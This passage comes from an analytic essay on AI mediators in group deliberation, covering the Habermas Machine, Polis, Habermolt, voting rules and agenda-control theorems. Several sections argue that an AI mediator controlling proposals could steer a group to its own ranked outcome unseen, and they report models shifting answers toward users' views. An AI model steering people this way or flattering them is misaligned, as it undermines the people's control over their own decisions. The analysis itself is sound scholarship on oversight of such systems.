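The members had no say over the question. A language model generated 10,000 questions from 175 examples, and the researchers vetted them and kept about 5,500. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that this violates one of the political theorist Robert Dahl's criteria for democracy, that members should decide what goes on the agenda. The examples could also carry assumptions into the questions. One asked whether to "further increase" taxes on corporations, which may suggest that these taxes have already gone up a lot. But Palomo Hernández concedes that generating the questions isn't strictly part of the machine and that a group could bring its own, so the objection applies to the experiments more than to the system.

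### Counting the votes

The simulated and real elections both use the Schulze method, which compares every pair of drafts as if they were the only two options in a majority vote. If one draft beats all the others, it wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the larger majorities count for more.

Suppose seven people rank three drafts. Three rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. The Schulze method measures the strength of a chain of wins by the winner's votes in its narrowest win. The chain from A through B to C has strength 5, while C's direct win over A has strength 4, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because its direct win has strength 5 and the chain from B through C to A has strength 4. A therefore wins, although four of the seven people prefer C to A.

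This matters for the coherence case because, once a group has a list of options, a fixed counting rule can pick a winner from a majority cycle without anyone exercising discretion. The order of votes doesn't matter, because the rule compares all the options at once. It can still produce ties, as in the three-voter cycle at the start, where every win is 2 to 1, but a tie-breaking rule such as drawing lots would settle those. But the counting rule can't choose the list or stop somebody from proposing a new option afterwards.

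Tessler and colleagues chose a rule under which near-identical drafts don't split the vote, which is useful when one model writes all of them. Chooi and colleagues argue that the rule gives minorities too little protection. If the model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and the voters see the neutral ones as interchangeable, the insult wins even if only a slight majority favours it.

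They would give minorities some power to block. Let μ(S) be the probability that the model writes a statement belonging to some set S. Under their rule, a coalition T out of n voters can block a statement if all its members prefer every statement in S to it and

μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. In the example, the neutral statements have a probability of 99%, so with ε close to zero any minority of more than 1% could block the insult. A coalition of 30% could block any statement that its members all like less than 70% of what the model might write.

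In tests with simulated voters, Chooi and colleagues found that the Schulze method could select statements that fell well short of this standard. Meeting it reliably requires many drafts. The number grows with 1/ε², so halving the tolerance requires about four times as many. Adopting the standard as a fixed rule would limit the mediator but wouldn't remove the model's influence. The model determines μ, so whoever trains it affects how much a minority has to agree on before it can block anything. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters would need to find the model's range of statements broadly acceptable.

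### Only the mediator can propose

In Shepsle's terms, the set of options that each member of a Habermas Machine group may propose, g_s(x), is empty. The mediator's set contains anything the model can write. Members can criticise a draft and rank it against others, but they can't propose their own text or amend a draft.

The last section showed that when only Ann may propose budgets, the town ends up with Ann's ideal. The Habermas Machine has no such ideal. It puts forward the drafts that rank highest in its predictions. If the drafts are varied and the predictions accurate, the members should see roughly what they would have chosen themselves. If either condition fails, though, they cannot add an option that was left out.

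Suppose a mediator offers the town four budgets, (3.5,1), (3.5,1.5), (4,1) and (4,1.5), all of which favour parks. The budget (3.5,1.5) beats each of the others by two votes to one, so the Schulze method picks it. Yet Ann and Cal both prefer the status quo of (2,2), which isn't on the list. The town therefore adopts a budget that a majority would have rejected, even though the vote was honest and the counting rule was fair.

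The experiments also gave members no way to reject both final statements. Members could give a statement a low rating, but their final choice was between two the machine had written. This did no harm because nothing they chose took effect. In their 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues describe the machine's statements as proposals that people may approve or reject. To let members reject a proposal, a group that used the system for real decisions would need a separate vote between the winning statement and the status quo.

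Palomo Hernández similarly complains that the design leaves no room for a discussion to end in open disagreement. Tessler and colleagues reply in effect that a group statement can record disagreement, for example by stating what the group accepts and what still divides it. That is possible, but the members can't write such a statement themselves, so they depend on the model to draft it and on the simulated election to select it.

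In one of the 2024 experiments, Tessler and colleagues gave people two proposers, a human and a machine. They recruited 75 groups of six and made one person in each group the mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for statements the group preferred. The other members compared that person's statement with the machine's and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

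This result favors the machine, although the human mediators were amateurs and there was no round of critiques. But participants preferred the human's text in the other 44% of comparisons, and they would not have had that text if the machine had been the only proposer. A group can therefore gain from letting somebody else propose as well, even when the mediator writes better drafts on average.

### What the models are free to choose

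The generative model's tendencies determine which drafts can win, because a compromise it never writes can't be chosen, however popular it would have been. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the 2024 system did nothing to make the drafts diverse beyond checking for exact duplicates. If the model writes a certain kind of compromise once in every 100 drafts, that compromise has about a 15% chance of appearing among 16 drafts and a 47% chance of appearing among the 64 used to produce a full set of four.

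The model can also introduce ideas of its own. The LessWrong explainer *habermas machine* describes the session on compulsory voting. The winning statement mostly opposed compulsion and proposed that the government invest in other ways to raise turnout, which no member had suggested. Finding a compromise that nobody has thought of is a large part of what people want from a mediator, but it is also a form of bundling. A member who opposed both compulsory voting and new spending could say so in a critique, but couldn't ask for separate votes on the two.

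Choosing among drafts appears to matter more than writing them. Tessler and colleagues compared versions of the system to measure what the reward model and the extra training contributed. The test involved 1,692 people in 349 groups, who held 1,047 rounds of deliberation. In their 2026 assessment, they conclude that the simulated election, including the predictions it relies on, contributed most to producing statements that members strongly endorsed. In the session on compulsory voting, a version without the election won the second round, but its statement was very similar to the others.

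The simulated election, the part of the process that members can't see, discards 60 of the 64 drafts before anyone reads them. If the reward model's prediction of somebody's preferences is wrong, the election can eliminate a statement that the members would have ranked first, and nobody would notice. Tessler and colleagues warn that such errors may be more common for people who write in non-standard English, and suggest showing members the predictions so that they can correct them. A member could also exploit the system by describing a more extreme opinion than they hold, and the effects are hard to predict.

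Making these predictions was difficult in 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model with no special training for the task, did worse than the small reward model that had learned from people's past rankings. Newer models may well do better. The system would then discard fewer good drafts, but members still wouldn't be able to see which ones.

From the members' point of view, the machine's choice of drafts is discretionary, even though it runs the same program for every group. Members can examine and debate the Schulze method, or a limit of one round of critiques, before they start, but they can't do this with a language model. Tessler and colleagues recognise that language models can handle such varied opinions because they don't follow prescribed rules, and that the resulting unpredictability can undermine the legitimacy of the results.

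The Habermas Machine therefore has discretion over options and bundles, but not over order or stopping. It also has a little real-time agenda control, because it writes the second set of drafts after receiving the winner of the first.

### What critiques change

Members who can't propose anything can still influence the text. In the three main experiments by Tessler and colleagues (2024), people preferred the revised statement to the original 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. This may have been only because the revised statement came later and they had put more work into it. To check, the researchers ran another experiment in which 245 people in 50 groups compared statements from a version of the mediator that received their critiques with statements from a version that didn't. The groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, so the critiques did make a difference.

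The critiques helped minorities in particular. The researchers converted each opinion and statement into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used those numbers to place it on a scale from agreeing to disagreeing with the question. They then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in each group statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised one.

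A sole proposer that takes account of participants' views is clearly different from one that doesn't. But the measure records only which side a statement leans towards, so a statement could score as a fair compromise and still leave out the point a minority cared about most. Chooi and colleagues add that the result is an average over many groups, so it guarantees nothing to the minority in any particular group. Outside raters who compared the machine's original statements with those of the human mediators found no significant difference in how well the statements included the minority view.

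The procedure also changed what people wanted, whereas preferences are fixed in Shepsle's model. Tessler and colleagues measured the gap between the share of a group that agreed with a position and the share that disagreed, and found that it grew by about eight percentage points on average. In the first experiment, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The gap didn't change in 75 other groups whose members read one another's opinions without a mediator.

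The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly in which 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Support for making it easier to enter the country through the asylum system rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change.

If a mediator can change majorities as well as choose what they vote on, it matters whether its own leanings cause the change. Tessler and colleagues looked for a link between how often the machine's statements leaned towards agreement and how far opinions then moved that way, and found none. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test wouldn't detect a mediator that steered people by emphasis or by leaving out an argument. In an exploratory analysis, opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, so mediation itself may bring people together,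 whether a human or a machine does it.

### Letting others write the options

Software can help a group deliberate without being the only source of proposals. On the platform Polis, participants write short statements and vote on each other's. On Habermolt, AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users, and any agent can add a proposal. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform and what happened when it opened to the public.

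| | Habermas Machine | Polis | Habermolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | The model writes them all | Participants write them, and the organiser can add or reject some | Any user's agent can write one |
| Order | Members rank the finalists together | Software picks which statement each person sees next | Agents rank all the statements together |
| Bundles | The model decides | Writers decide, in under 140 characters | Agents decide |
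| Stopping | After one round of critiques | No fixed rounds | No automatic end, but the creator can close the discussion |

Unlike the other two, which produce a winning text, Polis produces a map of where people agree and disagree. *Participants*, a guide from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, explains that people can agree, disagree or pass on each statement and don't need to vote on all of them. This gives the software some power over order, because if someone votes on only 30 of 300 statements, the software has chosen which 30.

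The system chooses statements semi-randomly. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing*, a statement's priority depends on how well it predicts where people fall in the range of opinion, how likely it is to foster consensus, and how new it is. The project says elsewhere that the system favours divisive statements because consensus statements reveal less about which groups exist. These aims can conflict. A statement that everybody would accept might help the participants most and still get less attention than one that divides them.

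The organiser, whom Polis users call the convener, has more obvious powers. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, reports that conveners can add statements before or during a conversation and show them to participants first. Under strict moderation, nobody sees a participant's statement until the convener accepts it. Under the permissive setting, statements appear immediately and the convener can remove them later. Polis doesn't tell the writer what the convener decided in either case. Published data often omit the moderation settings, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much the convener shaped the result.

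None of this power is essential to the system. The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* states that Polis works without moderation, although moderators can save people time by removing nonsense. Once somebody has set the topic and the first few statements, the platform can run automatically. Polis can therefore handle many competing proposals without anyone choosing among them case by case. But it never has to settle on one proposal, so it avoids the hardest part of the problem that the coherence case raises.

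### When the agents choose

Habermolt has to settle on one statement. Each user's agent interviews the user and keeps a record of their views. In a discussion, the agent writes opinions on the user's behalf, ranks the statements and can add one if it judges that an important position is missing. Habermolt then uses the Schulze method to choose the winner from the agents' rankings. When Low and colleagues wrote their account, they had recorded 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

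This system is the closest of the three to open majority rule, because a new proposal can arrive at any time. The platform places each new proposal in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents reconsider. If most agents rank the current winning statement in the top half, it will therefore still beat the new proposal at first. The placement rule gives the winning statement some protection without stopping anyone from challenging it.

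Low and colleagues took the opinions from ten deliberations and compared ten ways of turning them into a group statement. Two language models judged whether each agent's user would prefer the result to a statement that a single model had written in one attempt. Habermolt's own statements won 62% of the clear verdicts from one judge and 93% from the other. In a version closer to the Habermas Machine, where one model wrote 15 varied candidates and the agents only ranked them, the statements won 24% and 36%.

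The comparison is fairly weak evidence against the idea that a group needs a central drafter. The judges were language models instead of users, there were only ten deliberations, and Habermolt's agents had weeks to develop their statements while the alternatives came from a single session. The two approaches also did about equally badly at producing statements specific enough to act on. A single model told to be specific did best at that, though one of the two judges rated its statements as less representative of the agents.

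Giving every agent the right to propose doesn't guarantee a wide range of proposals either. On a scale where identical opinions score 1, the average similarity was 0.745 when agents wrote opinions from their records alone and 0.649 when they first interviewed their users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents that ran outside the platform, presumably on a wider range of models, produced opinions that were just as similar.

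Users can correct what their agents write, but they rarely do. Only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent on the platform had ever revised one. So although users formally hold the right to propose, their agents mostly exercise it.

Habermolt's agents also have some power over which issues come up. At intervals the user sets, an agent looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows the user's views well enough. Its standing instructions don't tell it to start new discussions, but it has tools for creating and suggesting them. An agent could therefore raise an issue that its user had never thought about, whereas the researchers who tested the Habermas Machine chose the issues themselves.

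## What a mediator gains by choosing proposals as it goes

The Habermas Machine writes its second set of drafts after learning which draft in the first set won, and then the process ends. Under the coherence case, a mediator could continue for as many rounds as it judged useful, choosing each proposal in light of the last vote. This would stop a group from cycling, but in many kinds of decision it would also let the mediator determine the outcome, even if the members look ahead and vote without mistakes. The theorists who proved this were thinking of committee chairs and party leaders, so it is easiest to start with a human proposer.

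### A list published in advance

McKelvey showed that if voters are short-sighted, a proposer can publish the whole agenda beforehand and still lead them almost anywhere. In a 1984 paper on "uncovered sets", Shepsle and Weingast worked out how much this changes when voters look ahead. In their model, voters choose between the status quo and the first proposal, then between the winner and the second proposal, and so on to the end of the list.

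An option x covers an option y if a majority prefers x to y, and every option that a majority prefers to x also beats y. In symbols,

x ∈ W(y) and W(x) ⊆ W(y).

When voters look ahead, the proposer can get only options that the status quo doesn't cover. Equivalently, the proposer can get an option if it beats the status quo or beats another option that beats the status quo.

In the town, (2,2) covers (7,7). Ann, Ben and Cal all prefer (2,2) to (7,7), so any budget that two of them prefer to (2,2) must also beat (7,7). The four-vote route from (2,2) to (7,7) therefore fails once the voters can foresee the final result.

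This protects the town less than it might seem to. Suppose the town hires an outsider who wants it to spend almost nothing, and the outsider publishes a list of two proposals, (0.1,0.3) and then (2.8,0). Ben and Cal much prefer the status quo of (2,2) to the first proposal. But Cal can see that if (2,2) survives the first vote, it will lose the second, because Ann and Ben are nearer to (2.8,0) than to (2,2). Cal is 6.05 from (2.8,0) and 6.01 from (0.1,0.3), so he votes with Ann for the nearly empty budget. Ann and Cal then vote to keep that budget over (2.8,0).

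The format of the list also matters. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that the reassuring results about foresighted voters assume the kind of list Shepsle and Weingast studied. Many agendas in Congress take other forms, which give the agenda setter more influence even when everyone votes strategically.

One alternative is to stop as soon as any proposal passes. Suppose the town adopts this format and the outsider, who now wants (7,7), publishes the earlier four-vote route in reverse: (7,7), (0,0), (7,0), (5,5). If all four fail, (2,2) stays. The voters reason backwards from the end:

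1. If they reach (5,5), it will pass, because it beats (2,2).
2. So a vote on (7,0) is really a choice between (7,0) and (5,5), and (7,0) wins.
3. So a vote on (0,0) is really a choice between (0,0) and (7,0), and (0,0) wins.
4. So the opening vote is really a choice between (7,7) and (0,0), and (7,7) wins with the support of Ben and Cal.

The town adopts (7,7) on the first vote. All three voters have read the whole agenda and reasoned about it correctly, yet they are all worse off than under the original budget. Requiring a mediator to publish its agenda therefore does little to protect voters if the mediator also writes the agenda and picks the format.

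### Choosing each proposal after the last vote

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a proposer who publishes nothing in advance. In each round, the proposer offers one alternative to the current option, and the winner of the vote carries over to the next round. The winner of the last round takes effect. Everyone knows how many rounds there will be and takes later rounds into account.

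This proposer has more freedom than one with a published list, but it can't commit to future proposals. The outsider's list worked because (2.8,0) was sure to come up if the town kept (2,2). Without a binding list, voters will expect a future proposal only if the proposer would want to make it when the time came. It wasn't obvious whether the extra freedom would outweigh the loss of commitment.

The paper's main example has four options. The proposer likes w best, then x, then y, then z. The option in force is z, and the three voters rank the options like this:

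| | Likes best | Second | Third | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The majorities form a cycle in which z beats w by three votes to none, and w beats x, x beats y, and y beats z by two votes to one each. In the two remaining pairs, z beats x and y beats w, also by two votes to one.

All three voters prefer z to w. With a published list like Shepsle and Weingast's, the proposer couldn't get w, because z covers it. The best outcome the proposer could get would be x, by listing x and then y. But with three rounds and no list, the proposer gets w.

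To see why, start with the last round. The proposer will offer the best option, in the proposer's own ranking, that can beat whatever is in force. That is y if z is in force, x if y is in force, and w if x is in force. The voters can work this out, so they can also work out what happens with two rounds left, and then with three:

| In force | Outcome with one round left | With two left | With three left |
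|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

In the first round the proposer offers y. If it passes, y will be in force with two rounds left, and the group will end up with w. If it fails, z will be in force with two rounds left, and the group will end up with x. So the vote is really between w and x, and voters 1 and 3, who prefer w, pass y. The proposer then offers x in the second round and w in the third. Both votes are again between w and x, so the same two voters pass each proposal.

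Voter 1 likes z best and y least, but rationally votes to replace z with y. Rejecting y would keep z for one more round and then give the proposer two rounds to reach x. The voters could keep z only by rejecting every proposal, and they can't rely on one another to do that because voters 2 and 3 would both accept y in the last round.

The procedure doesn't let a member move to end the meeting before the first proposal. If it did, the choice would be between z now and w later, and the motion would pass unanimously. Control over when the meeting ends therefore matters here as much as control over the options.

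### When the proposer gets everything

Ali and colleagues call a decision manipulable if, for every option except the proposer's favourite, there is another option that both the proposer and a majority prefer. They prove that a proposer with enough rounds gets their favourite option from every starting point if and only if the decision is manipulable. If the number of options is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two, one round fewer than the number of options is enough.

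In Shepsle's terms, a decision is manipulable when a sole proposer's favourite outcome is the only structure-induced equilibrium. That outcome is stable, but the group has no say in choosing it.

Whether the town's two-issue budget is manipulable depends on the proposer. It is manipulable if the outsider shares Ann's ideal of (0,0), the only stable budget when Ann alone could make proposals. Starting from (2,2), this outsider can reduce the total from $4 million to about $0.24 million in five rounds.

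If the outsider wants (7,7), the best proposal from (2,2) is about (6,6), which leaves Ben and Cal roughly as far from their ideals as before. The outsider can't improve on that, because (6,6) is stable under this proposer. In general, a decision on two issues is never manipulable if the proposer's ideal point lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideal points. This limit is loose here, since the outsider still triples the budget.

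A third issue removes the limit. Suppose the town also funds libraries, and the outsider's favourite library budget of $1 million is already in force. Ann wants nothing for libraries, Ben wants $4 million and Cal wants $3 million. At (6,6,1), the outsider proposes to raise parks and buses by $0.1 million each and libraries by $0.3 million. These are the distances from each person's ideal point:

| Budget | Outsider | Ben | Cal |
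|---|---|---|---|
| (6,6,1) | 1.41 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| (6.1,6.1,1.3) | 1.31 | 4.91 | 4.44 |

Ben and Cal accept slightly more of what they don't want to get more for libraries. The concession barely hurts the outsider, because a small move away from one's ideal point hardly matters. The outsider can later reverse it in the same way, by offering Ann and Ben a cut to libraries together with a small cut to buses. So a proposer can gain by adding an issue that is already settled to their liking.

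Ali and colleagues prove that with three issues, and voters who judge options by distance from their ideal points, a decision is manipulable whenever no four of the ideal points, including the proposer's, lie in one plane. Ideal points scattered at random would almost always meet this condition. The result holds even if all the voters nearly agree with one another and the proposer wants something far away.

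People's views on many issues often line up along a single left–right scale. The theorem still holds unless they line up exactly, but the improvements the proposer can offer may become tiny. The proposer would then need a great many rounds and voters who respond to very small differences. So the theorem is a better guide to what a fast and precise mediator could do than to what a human chair usually does.

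### Side payments and larger majorities

Decisions about dividing money or other benefits are also manipulable. Suppose three voters hold 50, 30 and 20 cents of a dollar, and there are three rounds. The proposer ends up with the whole dollar by offering, in each round, to take everything from whichever voter has the most. If the voters reject the first offer, the proposer can still take the 50 and the 30 cents in the remaining two rounds, so those two voters gain nothing by resisting.

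That result depends on indifferent voters always breaking the same tie in the same way. An earlier version of the paper by Ali and colleagues contains an equilibrium in which voters break ties against the proposer in the early rounds and for the proposer in the last two. The proposer then gets only 80 cents of the dollar.

Any other decision becomes manipulable if the proposer can attach payments to it. In equilibrium the proposer doesn't have to pay anything, because being able to offer payment is enough. A group should therefore be careful about letting a mediator attach compensation to its proposals, even though compensation looks like a natural way to settle disputes.

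Requiring a larger majority only slows this down. When n voters decide how to divide benefits and a proposal needs q votes, the proposer needs at most n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up. In a group of nine, that is at most three rounds if a proposal needs six votes and nine if it needs eight. The argument fails only if somebody has a veto, as everybody does under unanimity.

### Why a deadline helps the proposer

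All of this assumes everybody knows when the voting will end. Ali and colleagues also consider an open-ended version of the four-option example, in which voting stops only when voters reject a proposal or the proposer offers the option already in force. In that version, the proposer gets only y when starting from z.

Without a deadline, x can no longer be a final outcome. If x were in force, the proposer would then offer w, and it would pass. Voters 2 and 3 know this and prefer y to w, so they reject x when y is in force. With a deadline, the proposer could make x the last proposal, and the prospect of ending up with x persuaded voters 1 and 3 to accept y in the first round.

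When the options are finite and nobody is indifferent, extra rounds before a known deadline never hurt the proposer, and no deadline is never better for the proposer than a single round. A proposer therefore has a reason to invent a deadline, for instance by declaring a crisis or tying the decision to something that already has a due date. A mediator that controlled when the process ended could announce a deadline.

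In theory, a group can protect itself by ending the voting at an unpredictable moment, as long as the end comes without warning. But Ali and colleagues note that in decisions with side payments, three rounds' notice is enough to restore the proposer's full power. Three rounds might take an afternoon in a human meeting, but they could take seconds on a platform like Habermolt, where software agents rank proposals for their users. Even a very late announcement might therefore leave the proposer enough time.

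### Choosing what counts as an issue

In the town example, redefining the issues as the total and the gap moves the budget from (2,2) to (4,4), even under the one-issue rule. A mediator that chose the issues could define them in many other ways for the same budget.

Suppose the mediator allows two kinds of proposal. A "growth" proposal adds $3 for parks for every $1 it adds for buses, or cuts both in the same ratio. A "transfer" proposal cuts $3 from buses for every $1 it adds to parks, or does the reverse. From (2,2), Ben and Cal vote for growth up to (3.2,2.4). Ann and Ben then vote for a transfer to (3.6,1.2), where nothing more can pass.

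| The two issues | Where the town settles | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Parks, buses | (2,2) | $4.0 million |
| The total, the gap | (4,4) | $8.0 million |
| Growth and transfers that favour parks | (3.6,1.2) | $4.8 million |
| The same with parks and buses swapped | (1.2,3.6) | $4.8 million |

By choosing among these definitions, the mediator can decide whether the town favours parks or buses and whether it spends $4 million or $8 million. None of the definitions is obviously unfair, and a town might well think of its budget as a growth plan plus some transfers.

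This power has limits, though. If the two issues are at right angles on the plane, as in every row of the table, the total always lies between $4 million and $8 million, so the mediator could not take the town to (7,7) or to a total of zero. A mediator that defines the issues once and then lets members make the proposals is therefore much less dangerous than one that chooses every proposal itself.

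### The case for deferring to an expert

A group may still have good reason to limit its own choices. *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987) asks why the majority in a legislature would accept a rule that stops it from amending a committee's bills, when it could vote the rule down. The paper argues that committees know things other members don't, and that a ban on amendments encourages committees to learn those things and act on what they learn.

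For example, suppose a town spends $6 million a year on its bridges. The bridges need either $2 million or $10 million, with equal probability, and only an inspection can reveal which. The town wants to spend exactly what the bridges need, while the engineer who would inspect them wants it to spend $1 million more. Each party's loss is the square of the difference, in millions of dollars, between what the town spends and what that party wants it to spend.

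| | Town's average loss | Engineer's average loss, before the cost of inspecting |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 16 | 17 |
| Inspection, and the town may amend the proposal | 0 | 1 |
| Inspection, and the town may only accept or reject | 1 | 0 |

If the inspection costs the engineer less than 16 in the same units, the town should keep its right to amend. But if it costs 16.5, the engineer will inspect the bridges only if the town gives up that right. The town then spends a little too much on its bridges but is still far better off than if nobody had inspected them.

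Gilligan and Krehbiel find that a ban on amendments also makes it easier for members to infer what an expert committee has learned. If the group can amend, a committee whose preferences differ from the group's has a reason to be vague, because a precise proposal would reveal what it knows and let the group use that knowledge for its own ends. The group gains from banning amendments under a wide range of conditions, as long as the committee's preferences aren't too far from the group's and expertise isn't too hard to acquire.

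This is the best argument for giving a mediator some control, and it resembles the coherence case's claim that a mediator which has read everyone's views can judge better than a rule. But it supports much less control than the coherence case is meant to justify. The engineer makes one proposal, and the town can reject it and keep what it has. The argument doesn't require the engineer to make a series of proposals, bundle bridges with other issues or decide when the voting ends.

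The incentive argument also applies poorly to software. A committee has to be rewarded for learning because learning takes its members' time. A group can instruct an AI mediator to analyse every option and publish what it finds, without giving it influence over the result in return. The company that pays for the computing might want something, but the group can pay it in money. The worry about vagueness still applies if the mediator's proposals are biased in some direction, since its analysis might be biased the same way.

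Gilligan and Krehbiel also describe how discretion over the agenda grew in the US House of Representatives. Until at least 1857, members could appeal the Speaker's choice of who could speak. In 1879 the House accepted a report in which a committee argued that "no fixed and arbitrary order of recognition can be wisely provided for in advance", which is close to the coherence case's sixth premise. The committee wanted the Speaker to use discretion in the interest of full and fair debate.

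Two years later Speaker Randall refused to allow appeals. By 1900 Speaker Henderson would not recognise members until he knew what they meant to bring up, and in 1904 Speaker Cannon claimed the right, in the closing hours, to prefer members "with whom, perchance, the Chair is in sympathy". The House had reasons to accept this, including its heavy workload. But within 25 years a power justified by fairness had become one that a Speaker openly used for allies.

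### What carries over to an AI mediator

The theorems about agenda control assume a proposer that consistently ranks outcomes, predicts which proposals will pass and has several rounds to work with. They don't assume that the proposer has desires, so an AI mediator that scores possible proposals has a ranking in this sense even if it doesn't want anything.

The mediator also doesn't need to plan ahead. In the four-option example, the proposer can get w by treating every round as the last and offering the option it ranks highest among those that would pass. Ali and colleagues prove that this strategy does as well as any other. A mediator could therefore steer a group to the outcome it ranks highest, even if nobody designed it to, by repeatedly proposing the highest-scoring draft that it expects a majority to accept.

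It is less certain how well the Habermas Machine would predict the votes, because the model assumes the proposer knows everyone's preferences, while the machine's reward model only estimates them. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (Evdokimov, 2024) studies a proposer who keeps making offers until the voters accept one, when each voter knows something the proposer doesn't. The proposer can do as well as with full information if the voters' private information is very precise, no voter is better informed than the rest, and everyone is very patient. If one voter knows much more than the others, the result depends on how far the voters' preferences differ. Voters therefore can't rely on keeping information private to protect themselves from the proposer. Evdokimov also finds that raising the number of votes needed can sometimes help the proposer.

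Real-time control would get the group what was best for it if the mediator's ranking matched the group's interests, but those interests can reasonably be defined in more than one way. In the town, a mediator that made the worst-off voter as well off as possible would choose (2.5,2.5). One that minimised the sum of the squared distances would choose about (2.67,2.67), and one that minimised the sum of the distances would choose about (2.85,2.85). All three beat (2,2), and each would be stable if the mediator were the only proposer. The budgets differ by up to $0.7 million, and whoever writes the scoring rule chooses among them for the town.

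The ranking may also include political leanings that nobody chose. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) note that earlier studies have often found language models leaning towards left-liberal positions. Their own experiments show that these leanings aren't fixed. They asked ten models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, questions on ten contentious topics, varying the wording but not the underlying question. One version might refer to "undocumented migrants" and the other to "illegal immigrants".

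Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. When the closed models gave multiple-choice answers, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. Building a political assumption into the question had a larger effect than changing the terms, 1.14 points compared with 0.74 on a five-point scale.

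Models also moved towards the views of the person they were answering. In the nine models with enough data, answers moved 0.74 points from the models' answers to ordinary survey questions when the wording favoured the side liberals tend to support, but only 0.23 points in the opposite direction when it favoured the other side. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues can't say what causes the difference. Gemini also failed more often to give usable answers when the user was described as conservative. If a mediator had the same fault when it predicted members' views, it would have less information about some members than about others.

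These experiments don't show that AI-written proposals lean in the same way, because they asked models for their own positions, whereas a mediator drafts proposals from other people's opinions. Tessler and colleagues looked for a related effect in the Habermas Machine, a much older system, and found none. But the results make it hard to assume that a mediator is neutral. If its ranking shifts with the wording of the question, whoever words the question gains some of the power that the theory gives to the proposer. Members could also gain influence by stating their politics openly or using loaded terms.

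If the mediator's ranking changed during the discussion, its control might be weaker, since the theory assumes a proposer with the same favourite in every round. The case for putting the mediator in charge would also be weaker, because a mediator whose favourite kept changing could itself lead the group around a cycle, with a majority approving every step.

The voting record wouldn't show much of this. In the four-option example, all three proposals pass by two votes to one, and the voters who pass them understand what they are doing. The minutes would show that a majority supported every proposal the mediator made, but not that all three voters would rather have kept what they had.

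## Does a mediator without discretion revise forever?

The coherence case predicts that a group will revise forever unless somebody has the discretion to stop it. Endless revision is a different problem from instability. If the town holds only two votes, it stops at (3.5,1), although Ann and Cal would still vote to replace that budget with (2,2). Conversely, when the town's issues were linked, it had a stable budget, but voting on one service at a time never quite reached it.

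A group can therefore stop without a stable outcome, as long as it has a rule that eventually ends revision. Such rules exist even when anyone may propose anything.

### Coalitions that can only grow

*United for Change* (Elkind, Grossi and colleagues, 2020) models a community that wants to replace the status quo. Any member may put forward a proposal, and members form coalitions behind proposals. Each member can be in only one coalition at a time, and joins only if they prefer its proposal to the status quo. Members don't have to rank the proposals against each other, which would be hard with thousands of them. They want to end up behind a winner, so they will leave a proposal they like for one they like less, as long as they still prefer it to the status quo.

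In the simplest version, one person moves at a time, and only to a coalition at least as large as the one they are leaving. These moves must come to an end. To see why, square the size of each coalition and add up the squares. When somebody leaves a coalition of x people for one of y people, where y is at least x, the total changes by

(x − 1)² + (y + 1)² − x² − y² = 2(y − x) + 2.

Each move raises the total by at least 2. Five people who start alone have a total of 5, and the total can't exceed 25, which it reaches when all five are together. They can therefore make at most ten moves.

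The true limit for five people is even lower, because there are only seven ways to divide them into groups:

| Coalition sizes | Sum of squares |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 7 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 9 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 11 |
| 3, 2 | 13 |
| 4, 1 | 17 |
| 5 | 25 |

Each move takes the group further down this table, so the group can make at most six. For 100 people who start alone, the general argument gives a limit of 4,950 moves, which software agents could make quickly.

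The proof doesn't depend on what the proposals contain or who wrote them. The moves run out whether a mediator or the members write all the proposals, so nobody has to judge when the group has talked enough.

### Stopping in the wrong place

Elkind and colleagues call the process successful if it ends with the most widely supported proposal backed by everyone who prefers it to the status quo. When people switch coalitions one at a time, the process can end well short of that. Suppose ten residents are discussing the parks budget. Three want to add $1 million, four want to add $5 million and three want to cut $1 million, and each group has formed its own coalition. Seven residents would prefer an extra $1 million to no change. But the four who want $5 million can't move to a smaller coalition, and the three who want $1 million would rather have no change than $5 million. The process stops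 at once, with no proposal backed by more than four people.

The problem disappears if a whole coalition may join another. The four then join the three, and the extra $1 million has seven supporters. When all the options lie on a line, such moves always lead to the proposal with the most support.

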